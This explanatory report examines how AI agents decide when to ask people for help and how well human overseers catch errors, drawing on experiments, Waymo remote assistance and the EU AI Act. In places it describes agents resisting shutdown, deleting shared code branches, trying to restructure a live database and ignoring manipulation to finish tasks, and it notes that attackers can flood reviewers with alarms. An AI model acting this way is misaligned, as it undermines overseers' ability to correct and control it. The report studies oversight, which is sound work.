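Suppose the water-main agent makes 100 payments a month, 90 of 500 euros and 10 of 10,000 euros, with the same p, r and c as before. A gate on every payment prevents average losses of 2,175 euros but costs 3,000 euros. A gate only on payments above 2,000 euros prevents average losses of 1,500 euros and costs 300 euros. This comparison favors the first gate because it assumes that the engineer reads the hundredth request as carefully as the first. Even a well-chosen gate covers only the kinds of action its designer thought of, and a gate based on amount treats routine and suspicious payments of the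 same size alike.

Another method is to have the system ask when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) presents an influential example called KnowNo. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps only those that score above a cutoff. If one is left, it acts, and if several are left, it asks. The researchers set the cutoff using example situations with known right answers, so that the remaining options include the right action in a chosen share of cases, say 90%. This guarantee is an average over situations like the examples, and it can fail in a kitchen unlike any of them. The cutoff also doesn't account for the stakes, so a choice between two sponges can prompt a question as easily as a choice between a plastic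 bowl and a metal one.

The third method is to estimate how much an answer would improve the decision, which decision theorists call the value of information. In the earlier choice between replacing the hospital main and the street main, the hospital main has a 2% chance of breaking and the street main has an 8% chance. If an ordinary break costs 50,000 euros, replacing the street main avoids an expected loss of 4,000 euros. Replacing the hospital main avoids an expected loss of 2,000 euros if a break there is twice as bad, or 10,000 euros if it is ten times as bad. Choosing the wrong main therefore wastes 2,000 euros on average in the first case and 6,000 euros in the second.

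The agent assigns a 70% probability to the engineer saying "twice" and a 30% probability to her saying "ten times". The expected loss is 0.3 × 6,000 = 1,800 euros for choosing the street main and 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400 euros for choosing the hospital main. If it doesn't ask, the agent should choose the hospital main, even though "twice" is more likely. A reliable answer would remove this expected loss, so it is worth 1,400 euros. If the probability of "twice" were 95%, the agent should choose the street main, and the answer would still be worth 0.05 × 6,000 = 300 euros. But if the only possible answers were "twice" and "three times", the answer would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose the street main either way.

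The table compares these three methods on five decisions. Under the fixed gate, the agent asks about payments above 2,000 euros. Under the uncertainty trigger, it asks when its confidence is below 90%, and under the value trigger, it asks when the answer is worth more than the 30 euros it costs.

| Decision | Agent's confidence | Fixed gate | Uncertainty trigger | Value trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
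| List the streets alphabetically or by district | 50% | acts | asks | acts (€0) |
| Weight of the hospital | 70% | acts | asks | asks (€1,400) |
| Weight of the hospital | 95% | acts | acts | asks (€300) |
| Pay 10,000 euros | 98% | asks | acts | asks (€150) |
| Pay 500 euros | 98% | acts | acts | acts (€7.50) |

The value trigger makes the right choice every time, but only because the example supplies all the probabilities and losses, which real designers rarely have. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write software tools with occasional expert guidance. The system is designed to call on an expert when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the expert's time and the agent's chance of success falls below a threshold that depends on the risk. In the version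 they built, however, people set the trigger by hand or with basic heuristics.

The fourth method leaves the timing to the person, who interrupts when she sees something wrong. This works even if the system is confidently mistaken, but she has to watch the whole time. She may also interrupt at a bad moment, for example when the agent has changed only half the records in a database.

The system may also have reasons to avoid interruption. Overman and Bayati (2025) summarise earlier work on this problem in *The Oversight Game*. In the Off-Switch Game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot lets a person switch it off only if it is unsure of its own goal and treats the person's decision as evidence about what that goal should be. Garber and colleagues later showed that even a robot with the right goal may resist being switched off if it has information the person lacks.

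### Search, work or ask

The basic rule gives an agent two options, but an agent that lacks information can often look for it. Wang and colleagues study several agents that share one person. In their example, a procurement manager has an agent for each purchase, and each agent lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old orders for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while the question waits. She is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

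Searching becomes less promising with every failure. Let p now stand for the probability that the records contain the answer, and α for the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. It can fail because the records don't contain the answer (50%) or because they do and the search missed it (25%). After one failure, the chance that the records contain the answer is therefore 25/75, or one third, and a second search has a 16.7% chance of finding it. After two failures, a third search has a 10% chance of finding it.

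The best policy for an agent that has finished all its other work has two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it asks, and the number after which it stops searching while its question is waiting. They differ because notifying the manager carries a separate penalty, which the agent can no longer avoid once it has asked.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the manager is available half the time. The records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The penalty is 1 unit for each period of delay, 1 for the manager's answer, and 0.1 for each search. If the penalty for notifying her is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while she is away, stopping after five failed searches. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. If the notification penalty is 8, the agent should ask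 only after three failed searches. If it is 60, the agent should ask only after six, which is more searches than it would make with a question already pending.

When an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask its question now than to put it off. The manager may answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time from that work. In one of the paper's examples, a single unit of remaining work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the probability that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Being able to withdraw a question can have the same effect, because the agent can then ask without giving up its own search. A low number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent uses a person's time well.

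With several agents, somebody also has to decide which question the manager answers first. Wang and colleagues prove that a simple system, which gives each question a priority score based only on its own task, can't always choose the best order. In their counterexample, purchase A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing requirement. Purchase B is less urgent, and its chance is only 10%. If these are the only two, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a purchase C, which is even less urgent and whose requirement isn't in the records, she should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so scores based on each task alone would rank them the same way both times.

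The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so an exact solution soon becomes impractical, and the paper proposes an approximation. It computes the lowest achievable penalty for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the manager. The pair's penalty minus the sum of the two separate penalties is the extra penalty from sharing her. For instance, if she is available half the time and two agents can do nothing without her, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. If each period of its delay adds a penalty of 1 unit, the extra penalty is 2.

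On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the optimum. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order. Most of that saving comes from sensibly weighing searching against asking for each agent. A policy that does this but ignores the queue for the manager cost only about 1% more in these small cases. Coordinating agents around that queue matters more as the number of agents grows, and with 48 tasks it saved 12%.

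The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out the purchases, with a scripted manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time, coordination saved 11% on average, though the saving varied widely among the ten sets of tasks. When searching was still expensive but the manager was always available, it saved nothing. The agents made no mistakes in the 640 supplier choices and always recognised whether a document settled the requirement.

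The model leaves out the main risk in the basic rule, since its agents know that a requirement is missing, never act on a guess, and receive only correct answers. Wang and colleagues leave acting on a guess and repairing the damage later to future work. Their results are best read as advice on when an agent should ask a question once it has recognised that it needs an answer.

### The Oversight Game

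Overman and Bayati ask whether an agent can be trusted to choose when to defer to a human. At each step in their model, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it either plays, which means going ahead, or asks. At the same time, without knowing which it chose, the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The human cannot stop an agent that plays, because the model represents settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

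The main theorem states conditions under which giving the agent more autonomy can't harm the human. It requires a Markov potential game, in which each player's long-run value is the sum of a shared quantity, the potential, and a private term that the player's own behaviour can't change. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the whole gain must come from the potential, because the switch can't change the agent's private term. The potential is also part of the human's value, so the human can lose only if their own private term falls. The theorem rules this out by assuming that being asked less often never lowers that term, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption.

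This assumption can fail. The engineer may want the agent to consult her about the hospital, even if it would choose the same main she would, because she has to defend the decision to the city council. If the potential doesn't include that benefit, the agent can gain by asking less while she loses.

The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for designers to meet. They also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, and a reward one step later counts γ times as much, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40. The penalty for a dangerous action in their first experiment is 50,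 so even a small difference in rewards could leave the human with little protection over a long task.

In that experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a goal on a simulated grid by the quickest paths, then put lava across the paths in three places and left the agent unchanged. The control layer and the simulated human shared a reward that subtracted 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Under the basic rule with L = 50, c = 0.2 and r = 0, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of entering lava exceeds 0.4%. After training, the agent reached the goal without entering lava, and it asked on about 28% of steps.

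The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user hasn't made clear which guests. The researchers trained one language model to choose between acting on its own and asking the human, and a second to take the human's role. In scenarios not used in training, the first model asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones.

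This shows that a language model can learn to ask selectively if its training penalises it for the right mistakes. To set those penalties, the researchers marked the risky points and gave each a probability and severity of harm, which a designer can't do for unforeseen dangers. A language model that never got tired played the part of the human, and Overman and Bayati say the approach has yet to be tested with real people.

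### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already decide when to ask for human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the company uses remote assistants, who don't watch the cars continuously. When a car requests information, an assistant replies, and the driving software can use or reject the advice.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. This figure doesn't show how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says all seven companies it surveyed refused to disclose how often their vehicles do so.

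The companies divide decisions between car and assistant differently. At May Mobility, the car proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour and an assistant can approve it, but the software must still validate the result, according to the company's reply to Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey's office found that Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but the company said it had never used this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

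A moving vehicle also needs something safe to do if nobody answers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The truck needs a person to continue with an unusual plan, but it is designed to stay safe without one. This makes asking less risky, because a slow reply causes a delay rather than a crash.

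On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked a remote assistant in Michigan a well-chosen question and got the wrong answer. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

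When an error could kill a child, the drawbacks of asking hardly matter, so under the basic rule the car should ask if the assistant is less likely to be wrong than it is. One incident can't show which is less likely to be wrong, and the companies haven't published the figures that could. The incident does weaken the assurance all seven companies gave the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The car could also have stayed where it was until the bus folded its arms in, an option the basic rule leaves out. Waiting would have been the safest choice here, although a car that waited indefinitely at every vehicle it took for a school bus would block a lot of traffic.

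### When the system doesn't know that it should ask

The uncertainty and value triggers both rely on the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, so an overconfident system won't ask in the cases where asking would help most. Suppose the agent's real error rate on a payment is 2% but it estimates 0.4%. If the engineer's error rate r is 0.5%, the agent will judge her more likely to be wrong than itself, and it won't ask her even about a payment of a million euros.

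An agent may also fail to notice that there is anything to ask. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a coding agent building a daily sales report stops to ask which time zone defines a business day. An agent that used the server's time zone without asking would finish sooner, and its report would look just as good.

Tests suggest that current models often carry on without asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks on a simulated company's computer system, with important information missing from the instructions and a tool for asking the user. Each model ran 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question also came late, on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude Sonnet 4.5's. By then, an agent may have based a good deal of work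 on a wrong guess.

Newer models may do better, and not every session without a question is a failure, since an agent can sometimes find the missing fact or guess it safely. But the low rates don't come from a general tendency to stay silent, because the same model can offer unnecessary advice and fail to request information it needs. GPT-5.2, for example, was among the models that interrupted too readily in the tutoring test by Teo and colleagues.

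The share of incomplete tasks on which an agent asks is a poor score on its own, because an agent that always asks would get 100%. A fair test must also count questions on tasks where nothing is missing. Overman and Bayati did this, reporting that agents asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. Deciding what counts as a question also takes judgment. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark published in October, removes information from existing agent tasks and uses GPT-5.5 to find clarification requests in the agents' logs.

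An agent may recognise its uncertainty and still not reveal it. If developers reward only finished tasks, training will favour a guess that is right 60% of the time over a question that stops the work. The Oversight Game experiments suggest that a different reward can change this, at least for risks that the developers have marked. A fixed approval gate for large payments stops the agent however confident it is. Such gates would not catch the wrong time zone in the sales report, because no designer would think to list "choose a time zone" among the actions that need approval.

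## Do people catch errors at the points where they are asked?

Requiring the engineer to approve large payments protects the city only if she rejects the ones that shouldn't be made. Designers can choose where an agent stops, but they can't control how closely she reads what it shows her. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from people who use agents to write software or search the web.

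### How people supervise a coding agent

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code up to early 2026, together with nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified them.

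Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks something, or the user interrupts, so it is close to an interval as the term is used here.

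Anthropic sees this as users changing strategy as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The heaviest users are also unusual. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and may have been willing to hand over control from the start.

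Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. The researchers caution that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat. In the customers' agents, people had some involvement in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and at most 67% on the most complex. Approving every step is impractical on complex tasks because they have more steps, so the work that is hardest to check may also get the least checking per step.

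### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. This rate doesn't show whether users read the requests, since either careful or careless reviewers could produce it.

As with the bank's reviewers, someone who refuses requests at random can have the same refusal rate as someone who refuses only the harmful ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful.

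A user may also refuse a request because she prefers another approach, not because she saw a danger. The 93% figure leaves out people who have switched the requests off.

Anthropic's engineers describe approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some requests do need to be refused. The company's log of internal incidents includes an agent that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to restructure a live database. Neither the log nor the approval rate shows what share of bad requests people approve, but experiments can measure this because the researchers know where the errors are.

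### Experiments with hidden errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get the code to pass automatic checks before moving on, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but violated a requirement or failed on an unusual input.

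Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. They fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%) that did not make the checks fail. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than finding it. Participants who caught a defect also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing speed, cursor movement, heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish catches from misses, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. Measuring oversight by counting keystrokes or mouse movements would therefore have shown little about who was catching errors.

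Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that the experienced users in Anthropic's data have learned to spot errors rather than just to approve less.

The difficulty also arises outside code. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm run three web tasks at once with the browser agent Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct figure.

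In the final study, 12 other employees each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw the usual record of the agent's steps and screenshots. For the other four, they had a redesigned page that added a checklist of the task's requirements, a list of the assumptions the agent had made, and links from each item to the evidence.

Accuracy was 73% with the usual record and 77% with the redesign, a difference that chance could easily explain in a study this small. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. They rejected two correct answers with the usual record and none with the redesign, which accounts for the entire gain.

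The redesign helped participants find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, possibly because the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

Participants in these experiments may have caught more errors than they would in ordinary work, because they knew that researchers were observing them and they probably met more errors than most people do in a working day. A third of the agent's solutions in one experiment and half of its answers in the other contained an error that the interface didn't reveal. But people may catch more errors in their own projects, because they know them better than a task they have just been given and have more reason to care about the result.

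### Watching an agent while it works

Someone who watches an agent can sometimes stop an error before it does harm. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are interface designs that manipulate users, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. In one example, a GPT-4o agent was subscribing to a content creator when a misleading question led it to treat consent to personalised advertising as a required step. It consented without asking the user.

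Agents often failed to recognise such tricks. Even when their written reasoning mentioned the manipulation, they tended to put finishing the task first. People fell for the tricks too, but mostly through habit and mental shortcuts. Tang and colleagues then let people watch an agent and take over when they wished. This helped them avoid more of the tricks, because the person and the agent had some different weaknesses, but it also added to the overseers' mental load and narrowed their attention, so they overlooked other parts of the page. The agents in this study are now old, and newer ones may recognise more of the tricks, but a better agent wouldn't stop overseers' attention from narrowing.

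*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing work between agent and overseer, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions the agent took than whether people corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but people using them weren't correspondingly better at intervening once such an action appeared on the screen. Interviews suggested that, besides having the controls, people had to recognise while the agent was working that a particular moment needed their judgment.

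A stop button, then, is of little use to an engineer who sees nothing wrong.

### Why people miss errors

Approval fatigue can make extra gates counterproductive. In the earlier example of the water-main agent's 100 monthly payments, the engineer caught three-quarters of the errors whether she reviewed only the ten large payments or all 100. Reviewing the large ones prevented an average of 1,500 euros in losses, and reviewing all of them prevented 2,175 euros. If the longer queue lowers her catch rate to 30%, reviewing all of them prevents only 870 euros in losses. Reviewing every payment prevents less than reviewing only the large ones if her catch rate on the full queue falls below about 52%, even without counting her time.

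*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument in general form. It models a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that sending her too many actions can reduce safety. It also points out that an attacker can exploit this limit by flooding the reviewer with alarms, which can use up the attention she needs for the action that matters. A system therefore has to limit how often it calls on her.

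It is still uncertain how quickly people's attention declines when they oversee agents. Experiments with six or eight tasks per person are too short to measure what happens after hundreds of approvals, and the best evidence for approval fatigue is self-reports from users and developers.

People also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is going on and what it implies. An engineer who picks 20 mains herself knows why the one outside the school is on the list. If she comes back after two days to a finished package, she has to reconstruct the reasons from a record that may run to hundreds of steps. One Magentic-UI user in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said that it was hard to go back to something they hadn't checked immediately. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the agent's written reasoning or give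 up on it because there is too much. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Overseers take shortcuts when work is hard to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed what it produced. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests is a sensible way to save time when the tests are good, but it did not catch the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

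### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Automation leaves people to handle the rare failures, but it also takes over the routine work that kept their skills and their knowledge of the system up to date. As the automation improves, they become less prepared to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at judging what the agents do, because delegating work gives them fewer occasions to look for evidence, doubt a conclusion or build up knowledge. People then rely on the agents more and get even less practice. Newcomers may never acquire the skills. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers use people's reactions to train the next model, a careless approval reinforces the approved behaviour.

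Direct evidence supports the first part of this argument, that people oversee agents badly. Participants in the experiments missed many errors, developers report taking shortcuts and getting bored, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they felt distant from code they had to review.

The claim that people get worse over time rests mostly on other evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on earlier automation, studies of long-term AI use in various fields, and an early result that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connectivity between brain regions. But the essay writers weren't overseeing agents, and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show a loss of skill. For agents, there are only personal reports. For example, one of the 12 people in Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews felt that their coding was "getting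 rusty". The feedback loop is plausible but hasn't been observed. To measure a decline, researchers would have to test the same overseers repeatedly over months, ideally alongside a group that kept working without agents.

A person who intervenes less may be responding correctly to a better agent, so fewer interventions alone do not prove that oversight has worsened. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so errors that looked like successes could have inflated the success rate.

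Loss of skill would be most damaging under sparse intervention. An engineer who approves one package a year gets almost no practice from the approvals, and she gets no other practice if she no longer selects mains.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Having people **approve a plan** before the agent starts has some of the best support, because Chen and colleagues found fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies. The engineer can remove a step that switches off the break sensors before the agent acts. But a plan can't include what the agent discovers later. For example, the agent discovered that it couldn't find a child's price only after it reached the aquarium's website. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a reliable description of what the agent will do. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite work by He and colleagues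 in which taking part in the planning didn't lead users to trust the agent appropriately. Plan approval is therefore useful as a first check, but it doesn't justify removing later ones.

**Batch review**, in which the agent saves up its requests and presents them together, reduces interruptions. Two participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted clarification questions handled this way. It suits questions about preferences, such as how much the hospital matters, as long as the agent can do other work in the meantime. The case for batching approvals is weaker, because the engineer still has the same number of decisions to make and gets a long list to skim at the end. Participants in the first and last of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues complained about how much they had to read. Batching could help the engineer notice that two payments went to the same contractor,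 but these studies did not test whether it raises or lowers the number of errors people catch.

Asking the agent for reasons may make its errors harder to catch. In the second of the three Magentic-UI studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when the page summarised the process as a flowchart and 65% when it listed requirements and assumptions instead, though each format came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a model that Anthropic built to approve actions in place of the user did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could read the agent's explanations and tool outputs.

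A person who has to supply the reasons at least has to think about the case. Researchers call requirements like this cognitive forcing functions, and Dissanayake and colleagues note that they can encourage people to engage more deliberately with AI advice. Their value with agents is less clear. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had to write why they thought an answer was right or wrong, and in the last study they still missed nearly half of the errors. But they wrote their reasons after choosing yes or no, when people are more likely to defend their choice than to test it. Asking the engineer to name the riskiest payment before showing her the approve button would be a fairer test of cognitive forcing.

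**Planted test cases** are deliberate errors that an organisation mixes in with real requests. They can keep people alert and measure how many errors people catch.

The experiment with silent defects suggests the alertness may not last. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. But if one correct task is enough to end the alertness, the city would have to plant an error before almost every real request, which would double the engineer's reading.

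Telling people what they missed looks more promising. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51% in the next three tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also explain the improvement, since no group went without feedback.

Measuring a catch rate with planted errors takes a fairly large number of them. If the engineer catches 12 of 20, her real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The software also has to intercept any planted payment she approves, so that no money moves.

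The last remedy is **practice without AI**. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to preserve people's professional skills, rotate overseers and train them to recognise their own fatigue. The link between programming skill and catching defects supports preserving skill, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough, or whether an out-of-practice engineer who selects 20 mains by hand every spring would judge the agent's list any better in autumn. The time required is easier to estimate, since she spends every hour of practice on work the agent could have done.

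Designers can also reduce how much depends on catching an error in time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing drafts, doing trial runns and moving files to a recycle bin rather than deleting them. This is advice rather than an experimental result, but it doesn't require people to be more attentive than those in the experiments were. If nobody checks a draft before it becomes final, however, drafting only postpones the problem.

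### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as requiring that overseers be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

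People can intervene easily once they know they should. Participants in the experiments were able to edit code, reject answers and take over a browser, and most responded when a check visibly failed.

Monitoring for anomalies is much harder. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects in one experiment and 54% of the wrong answers in another, even though they had only a few tasks and no distractions. Warnings can't reliably make people alert to automation bias, either. The programmers knew that passing the checks didn't prove their code correct, but most of those who missed a defect were still confident.

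Few of the agents in these experiments would count as high-risk, and a trained specialist in a narrow field might do better than a programmer on an unfamiliar task. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A manufacturer could provide a clear display, a manual that explains automation bias and a working stop button, and still not know whether overseers notice when the system is wrong. Testing a sample of overseers on planted errors before the product goes on sale would measure the share they catch.

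Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but research on reviewers' limited attention also supports its argument. Anthropic would prefer rules that focus on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent effectively and intervene. Everyone in the programming experiment was in a good position by that standard. They could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent for as long as they liked, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects in the work they handed over.

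## What is gained and lost by taking the person out?

A person at an intervention point adds time whether or not she catches a mistake, so removing her usually speeds up the work. The speedup depends on her share of the work, how long the agent waits for her, and how many agents she can serve at once.

### How much time does the person cost?

Suppose a job takes an engineer 100 hours by hand. An AI does 95 hours of that work 50 times faster, in 1.9 hours, and she does the other 5 hours herself. The job now takes 6.9 hours, which is about 14.5 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the job can never become more than 20 times faster while she does her part, because even an instantaneous AI would leave her 5 hours of work. If the AI did her part too, at the same speed, the job would take 2 hours and be 50 times faster.

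This assumes she is free whenever the agent stops. Suppose she does her 5 hours in ten half-hour sessions, and the agent waits an average of two hours for each. The waiting adds 20 hours, and most of the speed-up disappears. Batching the ten sessions into two removes most of the waiting, provided the agent has other work to do in the meantime. If she spends ten minutes of every session working out where the job stands, batching also saves her 80 minutes.

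| Arrangement | Engineer | AI | Waiting | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sessions, no waiting | 5 h | 1.9 h | 0 | 6.9 h | 14.5 |
| Ten sessions, two-hour waits | 5 h | 1.9 h | 20 h | 26.9 h | 3.7 |
| Two sessions, two-hour waits | 3.7 h | 1.9 h | 4 h | 9.6 h | 10.5 |
| No engineer | 0 | 2 h | 0 | 2 h | 50 |

The engineer can also work on other jobs while she waits. With about six jobs running at once, one of them nearly always needs her, and she finishes a job for every 5 hours of her own time. In the 100 hours that one job used to take her, she now finishes 20, although each still takes more than a day from start to finish. With batching, she finishes about 27. Her own working time still limits how many jobs the city can complete. To complete more, it has to hire another engineer, have the current one look at less of each job, or let some jobs through without her.

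Automating one step can speed up the whole job much less than it speeds up that step. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool called AutoIND cut the time to draft applications to test new drugs on people by about 97%, making drafting about 33 times faster. Experts still had to refine the drafts. If drafting had been half of the work and refining took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1.9 times faster.

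OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar shift inside the company. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. If researchers only checked their agents' work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottleneck.

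### What happens when reviewers can't keep up?

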